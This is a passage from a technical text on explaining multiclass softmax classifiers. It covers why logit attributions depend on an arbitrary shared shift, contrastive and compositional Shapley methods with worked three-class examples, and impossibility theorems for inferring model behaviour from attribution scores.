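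One useful comparison does survive. Take two inputs, x and x′, that differ in one feature, and let δ_k be the resulting change in the logit of class k. Zhang and colleagues prove that ranking the classes by δ_k gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. The reason is that

P_k(x′) / P_k(x) = exp(δ_k) × Z / Z′

where Z and Z′ are the sums of the exponentials at the two inputs. The factor Z / Z′ is the same for every class, so only δ_k affects the order.

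Switching on x2 when x1 is already on gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Old probability | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| New probability | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| New divided by old | 0.85 | 2.32 | 0.31 |

Both rankings are B, A, C. However, the logit changes do not show which classes gain probability and which lose it. The change for A is positive, but A loses probability.

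The class at the top of the ranking gains probability and the class at the bottom loses it, unless all the logits change equally. This is because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the ratios cannot all be above 1 or all below it. The ranking therefore determines the direction of change for both classes when there are only two, but a third class ranked between them can gain or lose probability.

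The ranking is also by ratio, and a ranking by percentage points can differ. C loses 69% of its probability and A loses 15%, but A's loss is 12.2 percentage points and C's is 2.9. A reader who wants to know which class lost the most has to choose between the two measures.

The result extends to Shapley values for any softmax model, additive or not. Each logit equals the logarithm of the class's probability plus log Z, and log Z is the same for every class. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's logit scores equal its scores on the log-probabilities plus an amount that is the same for all classes. Comparing a feature's logit scores across classes therefore shows which class it favours most, even though the sign of each score is not reliable.

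### What survives the shift, and at what cost

Adding the same amount to every class's logit doesn't change the differences between logits, the centred logits or the probabilities. Later methods for contrasting classes build on these quantities, but each has a drawback.

**Differences between logits.** The logit of A minus the logit of B equals log(P(A) / P(B)), so a shared amount drops out. This is the relative size that Noé and colleagues want explanations to respect. The differences also contain everything needed to recover the probabilities:

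P(k) = 1 / Σ_j exp(−(F_k − F_j))

At (1, 1), A leads B by 1 and C by 4, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.018) = 0.721.

The drawback is that every difference concerns a pair of classes, and 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs. A common shortcut is to compare every class with one reference class, but this can mislead even experts. Zhang and colleagues used records of all live births in the United States in 2011, with twelve classes: alive, ten causes of death, and other causes. The standard plot sets the curve for "alive" to zero and shows the others relative to it. In that plot, the curves for all eleven kinds of death fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. In fact, the model gave the smallest babies a lower probability of dying from accidents. The curves correctly showed each cause relative to survival,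 but the expert read them as risks.

**Centred logits.** Subtracting the average logit over all classes removes the shared amount without singling out one rival. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, pointed out that an input with the same weight for every class has no effect after the softmax, and proposed subtracting the average weight. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, apply the same correction to the scores themselves. In the three-class example it gives:

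| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The original and the shifted logits both give this table. But x2 scores zero for A even though switching it on lowers A's probability. The plain average weights all classes equally, while the effect on the probability depends mostly on the classes that are likely at that input.

Centred scores therefore depend even on classes that the model practically never predicts. Suppose we add a fourth class whose logit is always −20. Its probability is never more than about one in a billion, and the other probabilities barely change. But the average of x2's weights falls from 1 to 0.75, so its centred score for A rises from 0 to +0.25, which makes x2 look like evidence for A.

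**Probabilities.** Scores on the probabilities need no correction, and their signs refer to something a user can observe. However, they depend on all the competing classes, as we saw when we removed C from the list, and they shrink when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example of the shrinkage with a single sigmoid (logistic) output. The logit is x1 + x2, and the reference input is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, and x1 gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is again almost 1, and each feature gets 0.25. The score of x1 is therefore half what it was at (50, 0), even though x1 contributes twice as much to the logit. For this reason, they prefer to explain the logit.

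### Gradients before and after the softmax

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare gradients of the scores before softmax with gradients of the probabilities after it, and mostly favor the probabilities. If a feature's weight rises by the same amount for every class, the gradient of a probability stays the same, because the formula subtracts the average weight, which rises by that amount too.

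The clearest case is a feature that raises every logit at the same rate, K. Each logit's gradient with respect to that feature is K, but the gradient of each softmax probability is zero. Two such features with different values of K would both be irrelevant to the prediction, but their logit gradients could make one look far more important than the other. Two training runs could even produce networks with the same predictions but opposite rankings of these features by logit gradient.

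Lerma and Lucas also ask which output a classifier's designers intend. Designers train the network on its probabilities, and even loss functions that take logits as input apply a softmax internally. If the logits were the intended output, designers would train the network to match target values for them.

However, gradients taken after the softmax can nearly vanish. In the three-class example, adding a constant of 10 to A's logit raises the probability of A at (1, 1) from 0.721 to 0.99998 and reduces its gradient with respect to x1 from 0.41 to about 0.00004. A's logit still has a gradient of 3 with respect to x1, compared with 1 for B's. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, but they recommend probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose path can include the change before the output levels off.

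They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient does not shrink toward zero when a class is very unlikely, but it still does when the class is nearly certain. In their preliminary tests with Grad-CAM, the logarithm gave almost the same images as the plain probability.

The recommendations of Shrikumar and colleagues and of Lerma and Lucas conflict because they address different errors. Shrinkage matters most when comparing scores across inputs, some of which the model classifies with near certainty, while the shared amount matters most when comparing classes or determining whether a feature counts for or against one of them. The probability seems the better choice for comparing classes or determining a feature's direction, unless it is close to 0 or 1.

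Gradients of probabilities are not completely reliable either, because two models' gradients are guaranteed to match only if their predictions are exactly the same everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

### The objection that a deployed model has only one set of logits

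A developer might reply that the shifted classifier is hypothetical, while the deployed model has one set of weights and computes 3x1 + x2 for class A. On this view, scores of 3 and 1 are correct.

This is correct about the computation, and the scores would help a developer who wanted to know why one logit was so large. They also matter if another part of the system uses the raw logits, for example to reject inputs whose highest logit is low, because shifting the logits would then change what the system does.

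The reply does not justify the step from "x1 adds 1 to the logit of B" to "x1 is evidence for B", because switching on x1 makes B less likely in both the deployed model and the shifted one. The shared amount does not affect the predictions, even though the deployed model has only one set of logits.

The training data may not determine the shared amount. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, analyse an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. In this setting, for each input to the output layer, the sum of its weights over all classes keeps its starting value, which is normally random. Training can therefore change the differences between the classes' weights but not their average. In the three-class example, x1's weights are 3, 1 and 0. If all three had started 2 lower, the same training would have ended at 1, −1 and −2.

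In practice, training moves the average output weights for reasons that have little to do with the classes. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, pulls the average towards zero. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, discuss language models, which treat every vocabulary item as a class. Drawing on earlier work, they trace a shared drift in the output weights to Adam, a common training algorithm. The drift can make the logits so large that rounding errors disrupt training. To prevent this, they subtract the average output weights after each step, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

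Engineers can also change the logits after training. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, shifted the output weights of language models before storing them at lower precision. For Phi-4-mini, they subtracted four times the average row of weights from every row. The predictions stayed the same at full precision, and with one simple rounding method the shift removed 71% of the distortion from compression. A logit explanation made before the shift would no longer describe the model after it. If a model squashes its logits with another function before the softmax, the shift needs a correction to keep the predictions unchanged.

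Even the program that computes the softmax usually shifts the logits. It subtracts the largest logit from all of them to avoid numerical errors, as Stollenwerk and colleagues explain. At (1, 1), our classifier's logits of 4, 3 and 0 become 0, −1 and −4 before the program exponentiates them. Both sets are part of the computation, so "the logits" could refer to either.

The shared amount might still carry information about how common an input is. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading exp(F_k(x)), suitably scaled, as the joint probability of input x and class k. On this reading, (1, 1) makes up 67% of all inputs under the original logits. Under the shifted logits it makes up 37%, and (0, 1) is the most common input at 40%. Training a classifier does not require either set of figures to be right. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that networks still learn something about how common inputs are, which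 would explain why logit gradients on real images look orderly. If so, a logit score mixes evidence that the input is typical with evidence about its class.

A deletion test on the logits cannot show which set of scores is better. Deleting x1 at (1, 1) lowers A's logit by 3 in the original model and by 1 in the shifted one, so each set of scores passes the test on its own model. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead, which is the same in both models.

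The axiom of model invariance can help settle the dispute only if one has already decided which output to explain. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a method model invariant if it always gives the same attributions to two models with the same outputs for the same inputs. Logit scores violate this axiom if the outputs are the probabilities and can satisfy it if the outputs are the logits.

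The effect on a real image can be large. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two equivalent output layers for an image classifier. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the class "bighorn" (a wild sheep) in a grid of several photographs. The bighorn photograph received 65.7% of the positive attribution with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

### Sigmoid outputs do not have this freedom

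Some classifiers apply a separate sigmoid to each logit instead of a softmax. Each class then has its own yes/no probability, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit now changes the outputs. With sigmoids, the original logits at (1, 1) would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.982, 0.953 and 0.5, while the shifted logits would give 0.881, 0.731 and 0.119.

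Unlike with softmax, strengthening a feature raises a class's sigmoid output exactly when the feature's weight for that class is positive, as Oh and Noh point out. The usual training loss for sigmoids also penalises a model for raising the logits of the wrong classes, so an increase shared by all classes affects the loss. Gairola and colleagues retrained output layers with this loss partly for that reason.

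In a two-class model with a single sigmoid, the logit is already a difference, so it has no shared amount to remove.

With several sigmoids, the problem returns if the system picks the class with the highest output. That choice depends only on which logit is largest, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. The +1 of x2 for A would correctly show that x2 raises A's output, but x2 would still favor B over A.

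## Methods that explain one class against others

A feature's score for the logit of class A may include an amount that A shares with every other class. Contrastive methods remove this shared amount by comparing A with something else. They differ mainly in what they compare A with, and that choice can determine whether a feature counts for or against A.

### Subtracting one column from another

The simplest contrast subtracts one class's column from another's, as we did earlier for A and B. For any feature i, the linearity of Shapley values gives

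φ_i(F_A − F_B) = φ_i(F_A) − φ_i(F_B)

At (1, 1), the earlier scores for "Why A rather than B?" are +2 for x1 and −1 for x2. They add up to 1, which is A's lead over B.

Chen and Guo write the formula for probabilities instead of logits. On that scale x1 gets 0.803 and x2 gets −0.347 (calculated before rounding the columns), which add up to A's lead of 0.456 in probability. The signs agree on both scales here, but the scales treat the third class differently. Suppose C's logit at (1, 1) were 4 instead of 0. The gap between A's and B's logits would be the same, so A would still be 2.72 times as likely as B, but A's lead in probability would shrink to 0.267 because both would lose probability to C. Logits are therefore better for comparing A and B without C's influence.

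A feature can have a positive contrast for a class and still make that class less likely. For A over C, x2 scores +1, but when x1 is on, switching on x2 lowers the probability of both classes. The score is positive because A's probability falls proportionally less than C's.

Contrasts can be added together. The score of x2 is −1 for A over B and +2 for B over C, so it is +1 for A over C. With 1,000 classes, 999 contrasts are therefore enough to calculate all 499,500, but the reader still has to decide which of them to look at.

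Subtraction also requires both columns to use the same baseline, output scale and features. KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features can break the last condition, because a feature missing from B's column would count as zero. Using the software to explain F_A − F_B directly is safer. Grad-CAM heat maps also can't be subtracted correctly, because the method removes their negative values.

### Weighting the rivals by their probability

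Wang and Wang (2022) proposed a contrast that does not require choosing a rival. Their weighted contrast subtracts an average of the explanations for all the other classes, in which likely classes count for more:

weighted φ_A = φ_A − Σ_{s≠A} α_s φ_s, where α_s = exp(F_s) / Σ_{k≠A} exp(F_k)

At (1, 1), B gets 95% of the weight and C gets 5%. If the explanations are the gradients of the logits, the weighted contrast for A is 2.05 for x1 and −0.91 for x2. This is close to the contrast with B alone because B is the only serious alternative to A at this input.

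Most gradient methods give the same explanation if they start at the probability, after the softmax, instead of at the logit. In the earlier formula for that gradient, the term in brackets for A is w_iA − Σ_k P(k) w_ik, which at (1, 1) is +0.57 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. This term subtracts an average over all the classes, including A. Dividing it by 1 − P(A), which is 0.279, gives 2.05 and −0.91 again, so the two explanations differ only in scale.

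When the model is nearly certain of A, the gradient of A's probability almost vanishes, but the weighted contrast does not. Adding 10 to A's logit leaves the contrast at 2.05 and −0.91, because the weights α_s leave out that logit. For plain gradients, the weighted contrast is exactly the gradient of the log-odds of A against all the other classes. Computing it from the formula therefore avoids the shrinkage that led Shrikumar and colleagues to prefer logits.

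Both versions show which small changes to an input would make A more likely, given the other classes' probabilities at that input. At another input those probabilities may differ, and a feature's attribution can change sign.

#### Repeating the experiments

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* repeated the main experiments and had to correct the original equation for altering the images, which had errors in its limits on the changes and in its step numbering. In the corrected version, each of N steps moves every pixel by ε/N in the direction given by the sign of its score, then keeps the pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The original paper gave ε as 0.001, but its authors told the reviewers that they had used 0.003.

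The reviewers altered ImageNet photographs in this way for nine networks and compared four explanations:

- the gradient of the target class's logit
- that gradient minus the average gradient of the other classes
- that gradient minus the gradient of the strongest other class
- the weighted contrast

Following the weighted contrast or the contrast with the strongest rival raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Following the plain gradient or the contrast with the average raised the target's logit instead.

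A second experiment used a network that identifies 200 species of bird. The reviewers chose images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, then kept only the regions that an explanation marked as positive, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. They measured each class's share of the combined probability of the top two. With Grad-CAM, modified to keep its negative values, the averages were:

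| Class and regions kept | Share before | Share after, logit map | Share after, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most likely class, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The last row shows the effect of keeping only the regions that supposedly count against the second class, which should lower that class's share. The share rose from 0.288 to 0.402 with the logit map but fell to 0.199 with the weighted map.

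The reviewers were not surprised that the weighted contrast did best, because these tests score explanations by their effect on probabilities, and the weighted contrast is essentially a gradient of a probability. They also noted that people had often started from the softmax output before, and that the original Grad-CAM paper mentions this option. They thought the paper's main value was in showing what the softmax step does and in producing clearer heat maps.

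For the top two species, the logit maps looked alike apart from their intensity, while the weighted maps were nearly complementary. Subtracting the average over the other species barely changed the logit maps. This suggests that the two leading species shared evidence that the average species lacked, so subtracting an average over all 200 could not remove it. The reviewers could not reproduce the look of the original heat maps. In their selected images, ordinary Grad-CAM marked much larger areas as negative than as positive, while Wang and Wang had reported the opposite.

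The weighted map's advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. On images where the second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the logit map's positive regions gave the top class a probability of 0.981, and keeping the weighted map's gave 0.979. The weighted map was still better at finding negative regions. The reviewers suggest that the many unlikely classes cancel one another out, leaving little to subtract. When a confident model is wrong, a contrast would still be useful, and the developer can compare the predicted class with the correct one.

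The method also works better with some explanation techniques than with others. With a modified version of FullGrad, another gradient method, every value in the heat maps was negative until the reviewers normalised them. On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense, with or without the contrast. A method that tracks attention between the patches gave better results.

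### Redrawing the curves of an additive model

Because of shift invariance, many sets of curves give an additive model the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues developed Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API) to choose which set to show. It answers the question of whether, on average, a class becomes more or less likely as a feature increases. API chooses the curves according to two axioms:

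- **Monotonicity.** Wherever a class's curve rises or falls, the class's log-probability must on average do the same. The average covers all data points with that value of the feature.
- **Smoothness.** The curves must have no unnecessary jumps. Among the equivalent sets of curves, API minimises the sum of the squared slopes and squared jumps.

The algorithm treats each feature separately and goes through its values one at a time:

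1. For each class, calculate the average slope of the log-probability at this value.
2. Subtract the average slope of all the classes' curves from each curve's slope. This makes the sum of squared slopes as small as possible.
3. Check the signs. If a curve now slopes the wrong way, add the smallest common amount to all the slopes that corrects it.
4. Add up the corrected slopes along the feature to get the new curves.

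If f′_k is the original slope for class k and f̄′ is the average over the classes, steps 2 and 3 amount to adding

g′ = max( −f′_{J+}, min( −f̄′, −f′_{J−} ) )

to every slope. J+ is the class whose log-probability rises least among those that rise, and J− is the class whose log-probability falls least among those that fall. A suitable amount always exists because logit changes and log-probability changes put the classes in the same order. One common shift can therefore place zero between the rising classes and the falling ones.

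In the three-class example, if all four inputs are equally common, switching on x2 changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −0.23, +0.77 and −1.23 on average. Step 2 turns the logit changes of 1, 2 and 0 into 0, 1 and −1. The new values pass the sign check, but only because the axiom allows a flat curve for a class whose probability is falling. A reader of A's curve would conclude that x2 has no effect on A.

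API does correct the problem that a negligible class causes for centred logits. With a fourth class whose logit is always −20, simple centring gave x2 a score of +0.25 for A. That sign is wrong, so API's step 3 lowers all the slopes by another 0.25, which makes A's curve flat again.

#### What the infant mortality plots were hiding

The data on infant deaths show how much the choice of curves can matter. The standard plots relative to "alive" made every cause of death look more likely at low birthweights. They also made every cause look more likely at low Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's health from 0 to 10 and were taken here five minutes after birth. All eleven curves fell as the score rose from 0 to 9.

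After API, the causes of death showed different patterns across birthweights. At low birthweights, the model gave higher probabilities to deaths from premature birth, respiratory distress and bacterial sepsis, among other causes. Sudden unexpected infant death became only slightly more likely, and fatal accidents became less likely. The risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kg and was lower for smaller babies.

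For the Apgar score, deaths from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and haemorrhage peaked at scores of 3 to 4, while the risk from malformations and sepsis kept increasing as the score fell. Medical experts confirmed the birthweight patterns.

The new curves describe the model's predictions, which were not very accurate about the cause of death. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same type of model on a version of the data that included only 1% of the survivors, its average accuracy over the twelve classes was 23.6%. Guessing would give about 8%, and an unrestricted boosted-tree model reached only 24.6%.

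An average slope can also hide opposite effects. If C's logit in the three-class example were always 1.5, switching on x2 would raise the probability of A from 0.154 to 0.186 when x1 is off but lower it from 0.736 to 0.690 when x1 is on, and no single curve for x2 could show both changes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest applying API to explanation methods such as LIME, which approximate a complicated model with a simple one. This would help if the simple model had its own softmax. But LIME fits probabilities directly by default, so its coefficients do not have the freedom that API is designed to remove.

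### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues object to explaining class probabilities one at a time. They developed Shapley compositions, which describe how each feature changes the whole set of probabilities. The method uses a geometry designed for data in which only relative sizes matter, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock.

In this geometry, named after the statistician John Aitchison, adding two sets of probabilities means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

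p ⊕ q = (p_1 q_1, …, p_K q_K) / Σ_j p_j q_j

Adding two distributions multiplies their probabilities, subtracting divides them, and scaling by a number raises each probability to that power. The uniform distribution acts as zero, because adding it changes nothing. A Shapley composition uses the ordinary Shapley formula with these operations, and v(S) is a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Each feature therefore gets K positive numbers that sum to 1.

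In the three-class example, the compositions at (1, 1) are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| x2 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

Multiplying the two rows class by class and rescaling gives the classifier's prediction of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, which is what completeness means in the new geometry. The baseline can be left out of the product because it is uniform.

Noé and colleagues prove that the composition is the only attribution that satisfies the Shapley conditions, such as linearity, symmetry and completeness, when they are restated for this geometry. Unlike the ordinary theorem, this one covers all the classes together, so it puts their scores on a common scale. However, it assumes that ratios are the right way to measure change. If change is measured in percentage points instead, ordinary Shapley values on the probabilities are the only attribution that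 satisfies the conditions.

#### The link to centred logits

A standard way to turn a composition into ordinary scores is the centred log-ratio, which subtracts the average logarithm from each logarithm:

clr_k(p) = log p_k − (1/K) Σ_j log p_j

For a softmax classifier, all the log-probabilities contain the same log Z term, so subtracting their average cancels it and leaves the logit minus the average logit. Taking centred log-ratios also turns the operation ⊕ into ordinary addition, so the centred log-ratios of a Shapley composition are the Shapley values of the centred logits. In the example, these are the centred scores from earlier, (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) for x1 and (0, 1, −1) for x2. If the baseline is a whole data set, this equality holds only if the method averages the log-ratios rather than the probabilities.

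The contrast between any two classes is the difference between these scores. For x2, A minus B is 0 − 1 = −1, as before. The square root of the sum of a feature's squared scores is a measure of its overall strength, which is 2.16 for x1 and 1.41 for x2.

The table and the centred scores can give different impressions of the same composition. In the table, x2 has 0.245 for A, less than the neutral value of 1/3, so it seems to count against A, but its centred score for A is exactly 0. The table shows what x2 would do to a uniform prediction, while the centred score compares the logarithm of A's value with the average logarithm over the classes. Whether x2 raises or lowers the probability of A also depends on the starting probabilities. If these were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for A, B and C, combining them with x2's composition would raise A from 0.1 to 0.150, because C would lose much of its probability.

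Logarithms also give rare classes as much influence as common ones. A class whose probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion contributes as much as one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0005. A fourth class that the model never predicts can therefore shift every centred score. Probabilities of zero, which a random forest can produce, have no logarithm, so the user must first replace them with small positive numbers.

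### Categorical Shapley values count flips between classes

A drop in class A's probability does not show which class gained. *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values* (Franceschi, Zor and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with categorical Shapley values, each of which is the probability that adding a feature flips the prediction from one particular class to another. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other kinds of output.

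The method treats a prediction as a random draw from the class probabilities. One way to make such a draw is to add random noise to each logit and pick the class with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each class wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. For a feature i and a set S of other features, the calculation works like this:

1. Draw one noise value for each class.
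2. Add the noise to the logits without feature i and note the winning class, s.
3. Add the same noise to the logits with feature i and note the winning class, r.
4. Find the probability of each pair (s, r), then average over all the sets S with the Shapley weights.

In symbols, the value for a flip from s to r is

q_i(s → r) = Σ_S weight(S) × P(s wins without i and r wins with i)

Both draws must use the same noise, because otherwise a feature with no effect could appear to flip a 50:50 prediction half the time.

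Franceschi and colleagues derive exact formulas, so nobody has to simulate the noise. For a class r that wins both times, their result simplifies to

P(r wins both times) = 1 / Σ_j max( exp(F_j − F_r), exp(F′_j − F′_r) )

where F and F′ are the logits without and with the feature. Take x2 with x1 already on. The probability that A wins both times is 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.050) = 0.705. A wins without x2 with probability 0.844, so the remaining 0.138 must be flips away from A. They all go to B, because a flip can only go to a class whose logit rises by more.

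Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives:

| Flip | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.316 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.130 |
| C to A | 0.177 | 0.024 |
| C to B | 0.007 | 0.112 |
| Any flip | 0.500 | 0.266 |

x2 takes some probability from C and gives it to A, but it moves more from A to B. A's gains minus its losses are 0.024 − 0.130 = −0.106, the ordinary Shapley value of x2 on A's probability. Franceschi and colleagues prove that this always holds, so categorical values add detail to the SHAP scores for the probabilities without contradicting them.

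The extra detail matters most when effects cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values are zero, because each feature raises the output to 1 when added first and returns it to 0 when added second. The flip probabilities show that each feature changes the output in both orders. On a classifier for three species of iris, Franceschi and colleagues ranked the features by their probability of causing any flip. This ranking differed from the usual SHAP ranking for about 80% of the training examples, and about a third of those disagreements involved the top feature.

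Their other criticisms of ordinary Shapley values are less convincing. They find it inconsistent that one feature can be the most important for all three species, because when one class becomes more likely the others must become less likely. But a feature can have the largest absolute score for every class by raising some and lowering others, as x1 does in our example, where it raises A and lowers B and C. They also see no obvious way to make contrastive statements with these values, but we can subtract one class's column of scores from another's. The difference is not the probability that a feature flips one class to another. For x1, the score for A over B is 0.803, while the probability that it flips B to A is 0.316.

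#### X-rays, photographs and job titles

The 2023 study demonstrates the method on three examples of detecting pneumonia in X-rays and identifying its subtype. Flips suit this problem because an ordinary map for one subtype can mix evidence of pneumonia with evidence about which subtype it is. A flip from "healthy" to a subtype concerns whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, and a flip between subtypes concerns which subtype it shows. Three examples cannot establish whether this distinction would help radiologists.

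In the later study, a network correctly identified an Egyptian cat in a photograph. The ears and tail moved probability to the cat from "fox squirrel", while a paw moved it from "plastic bag". Franceschi and colleagues also compared how the language model GPT-2 completed sentences such as "He works as a" and "She works as a". Changing the subject from male to female flipped the completion from "pilot" to "nurse" with a probability of 0.29. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the most common flip was from "lawyer" to "nurse", with a probability of 0.07.

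Each feature has six possible flips when there are three classes and 999,000 when there are 1,000. For the photographs, the researchers kept the 25 most likely classes and merged the rest into "other".

#### The flips depend on how the draws share their randomness

Franceschi and colleagues state that categorical values do not depend on how the random draws work, provided that each draw has the right probabilities. The three-class example contradicts this. Instead of adding Gumbel noise, we could lay A, B and C end to end along a line of length 1, give each class a stretch as long as its probability, and pick the class at a random point. Using the same point with and without the feature also shares the randomness. For x2, the flips would now be:

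| Flip | Gumbel noise | Point on a line |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| C to A | 0.024 | 0 |
| C to B | 0.112 | 0.136 |

Each class's net gain is the same in both columns, but flips from C to A occur only with Gumbel noise, so the class probabilities alone do not determine the flip probabilities. Gumbel noise is still a reasonable choice because, unlike the line, it gives results that do not depend on the order in which the classes are listed.

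Most deployed classifiers predict the most likely class rather than drawing one at random. When x1 is on, that class is A whether x2 is on or off, so a user would see no change in the prediction. The flip probability of 0.138 describes only a shift in probability.

### One feature, one class, opposite signs

All these methods can score x2 for class A at (1, 1). The last column adds class D, whose logit is always −20:

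| Method | Three classes | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, logits | −1 | −1 |
| A over C, logits | +1 | +1 |
| Gradient after the softmax, term in brackets | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| API, change in A's curve | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley composition, centred log-ratio | 0 | +0.25 |
| Categorical values, A's gains minus losses | −0.106 | −0.106 |

With D added, the softmax gradient and the Shapley composition give x2 opposite signs, although the model, the input and the class are the same. The gradient is negative because it measures the effect on A's probability at this input, where B is the only other class with a substantial probability and x2 raises its score more than A's. The composition is positive because it compares A with the average of all the classes, in which D counts as much as B. A user who wants to know whether x2 made A more likely needs the gradient or the categorical values. The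 composition is more useful for recovering the ratios between all the classes.

These methods all show x2 favouring B over A and A over C. They differ only in where they place zero in that order.

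## Mathematical limits on inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

The choice of contrast determines which output a score explains, but not what a reader can conclude from the score about the model. Most readers take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero to mean that the feature makes little difference. The earlier model that multiplies its two inputs is a counterexample, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general.

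### The reader's inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as a statistician with two hypotheses. The reader looks at one input and one feature, and wants to know how the output responds when that feature moves by up to δ in either direction while the others stay fixed. The first hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the second that it falls. The reader sees only the attributions and then picks a hypothesis, if necessary with the help of a coin. Two numbers grade the reader's rule:

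- Specificity is the probability of picking the first hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability of picking the second hypothesis when it is true.

Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "it falls" gives 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the attributions has a total of exactly 1. The theorem is that a rule based on the attributions can't guarantee more:

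specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It holds under four conditions:

- **Completeness**, in the same sense as before.
- **Linearity**, in a narrower sense than before. If the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- **A baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood.** Some baseline values of the feature must lie more than δ from the input's value. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
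- **A rich model class.** Whatever the behaviour near the input, the class must contain models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units can do this.

SHAP with interventional removal and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal, but proving it would take a different technique. LIME and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

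The bound holds even if the reader's rule uses the scores for every feature and every class. It also holds for contrastive scores, because the logit of A minus the logit of B is itself an output, and a rich class of models can give that output any shape near the input.

### The same score for a rising and a falling output

One feature is enough to see why. Suppose a class's logit depends on a single feature x, the input is x = 3 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness alone then fixes the score, whatever the method: it is the logit at 3 minus the logit at 0. The reader wants to know what the logit does between 2.5 and 3.5. Here are four possible models:

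| Logit from 2.5 upwards | Logit below 2.5 | Logit at 0 | Logit at 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (rises) | x | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 6 − x (falls) | 1.4x | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| x (rises) | 5 − x | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 − x (falls) | 5 − 0.6x | 5 | 3 | −2 |

In the second model, the input has a score of +3 even though the output is falling as the input increases. The model could describe a drug that helps up to a certain dose and then begins to do harm. A dose of 3 is better than none, as the score indicates, but a patient who increased the dose because of the score would do worse.

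The proof also follows from the first two models. They have the same score, so the reader's rule gives "it falls" with the same probability p for both. The specificity is then at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such a pair for any two behaviours and any score. They keep the model unchanged near the input and adjust the slope of a straight line further away until the baseline average has the value needed for that score. With several features, linearity lets them do this for one feature at a time.

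Making the logit at 0 equal to 3 just as easily gives a score of zero. This matters because people rely on such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, at the input x = 1. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and use a baseline with mean 0 and a wide enough spread. The score and the slope then have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. The error here is in the opposite direction, with negative scores for rising outputs. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a baseline that takes the values −0.8 and 0.8 equally often, the score is −0.64 and the slope is +1.

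### Experiments on eight data sets

Attributions might still be more reliable for trained networks than for models constructed as counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalones) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each data set, with different random seeds, and used 20 test examples per data set.

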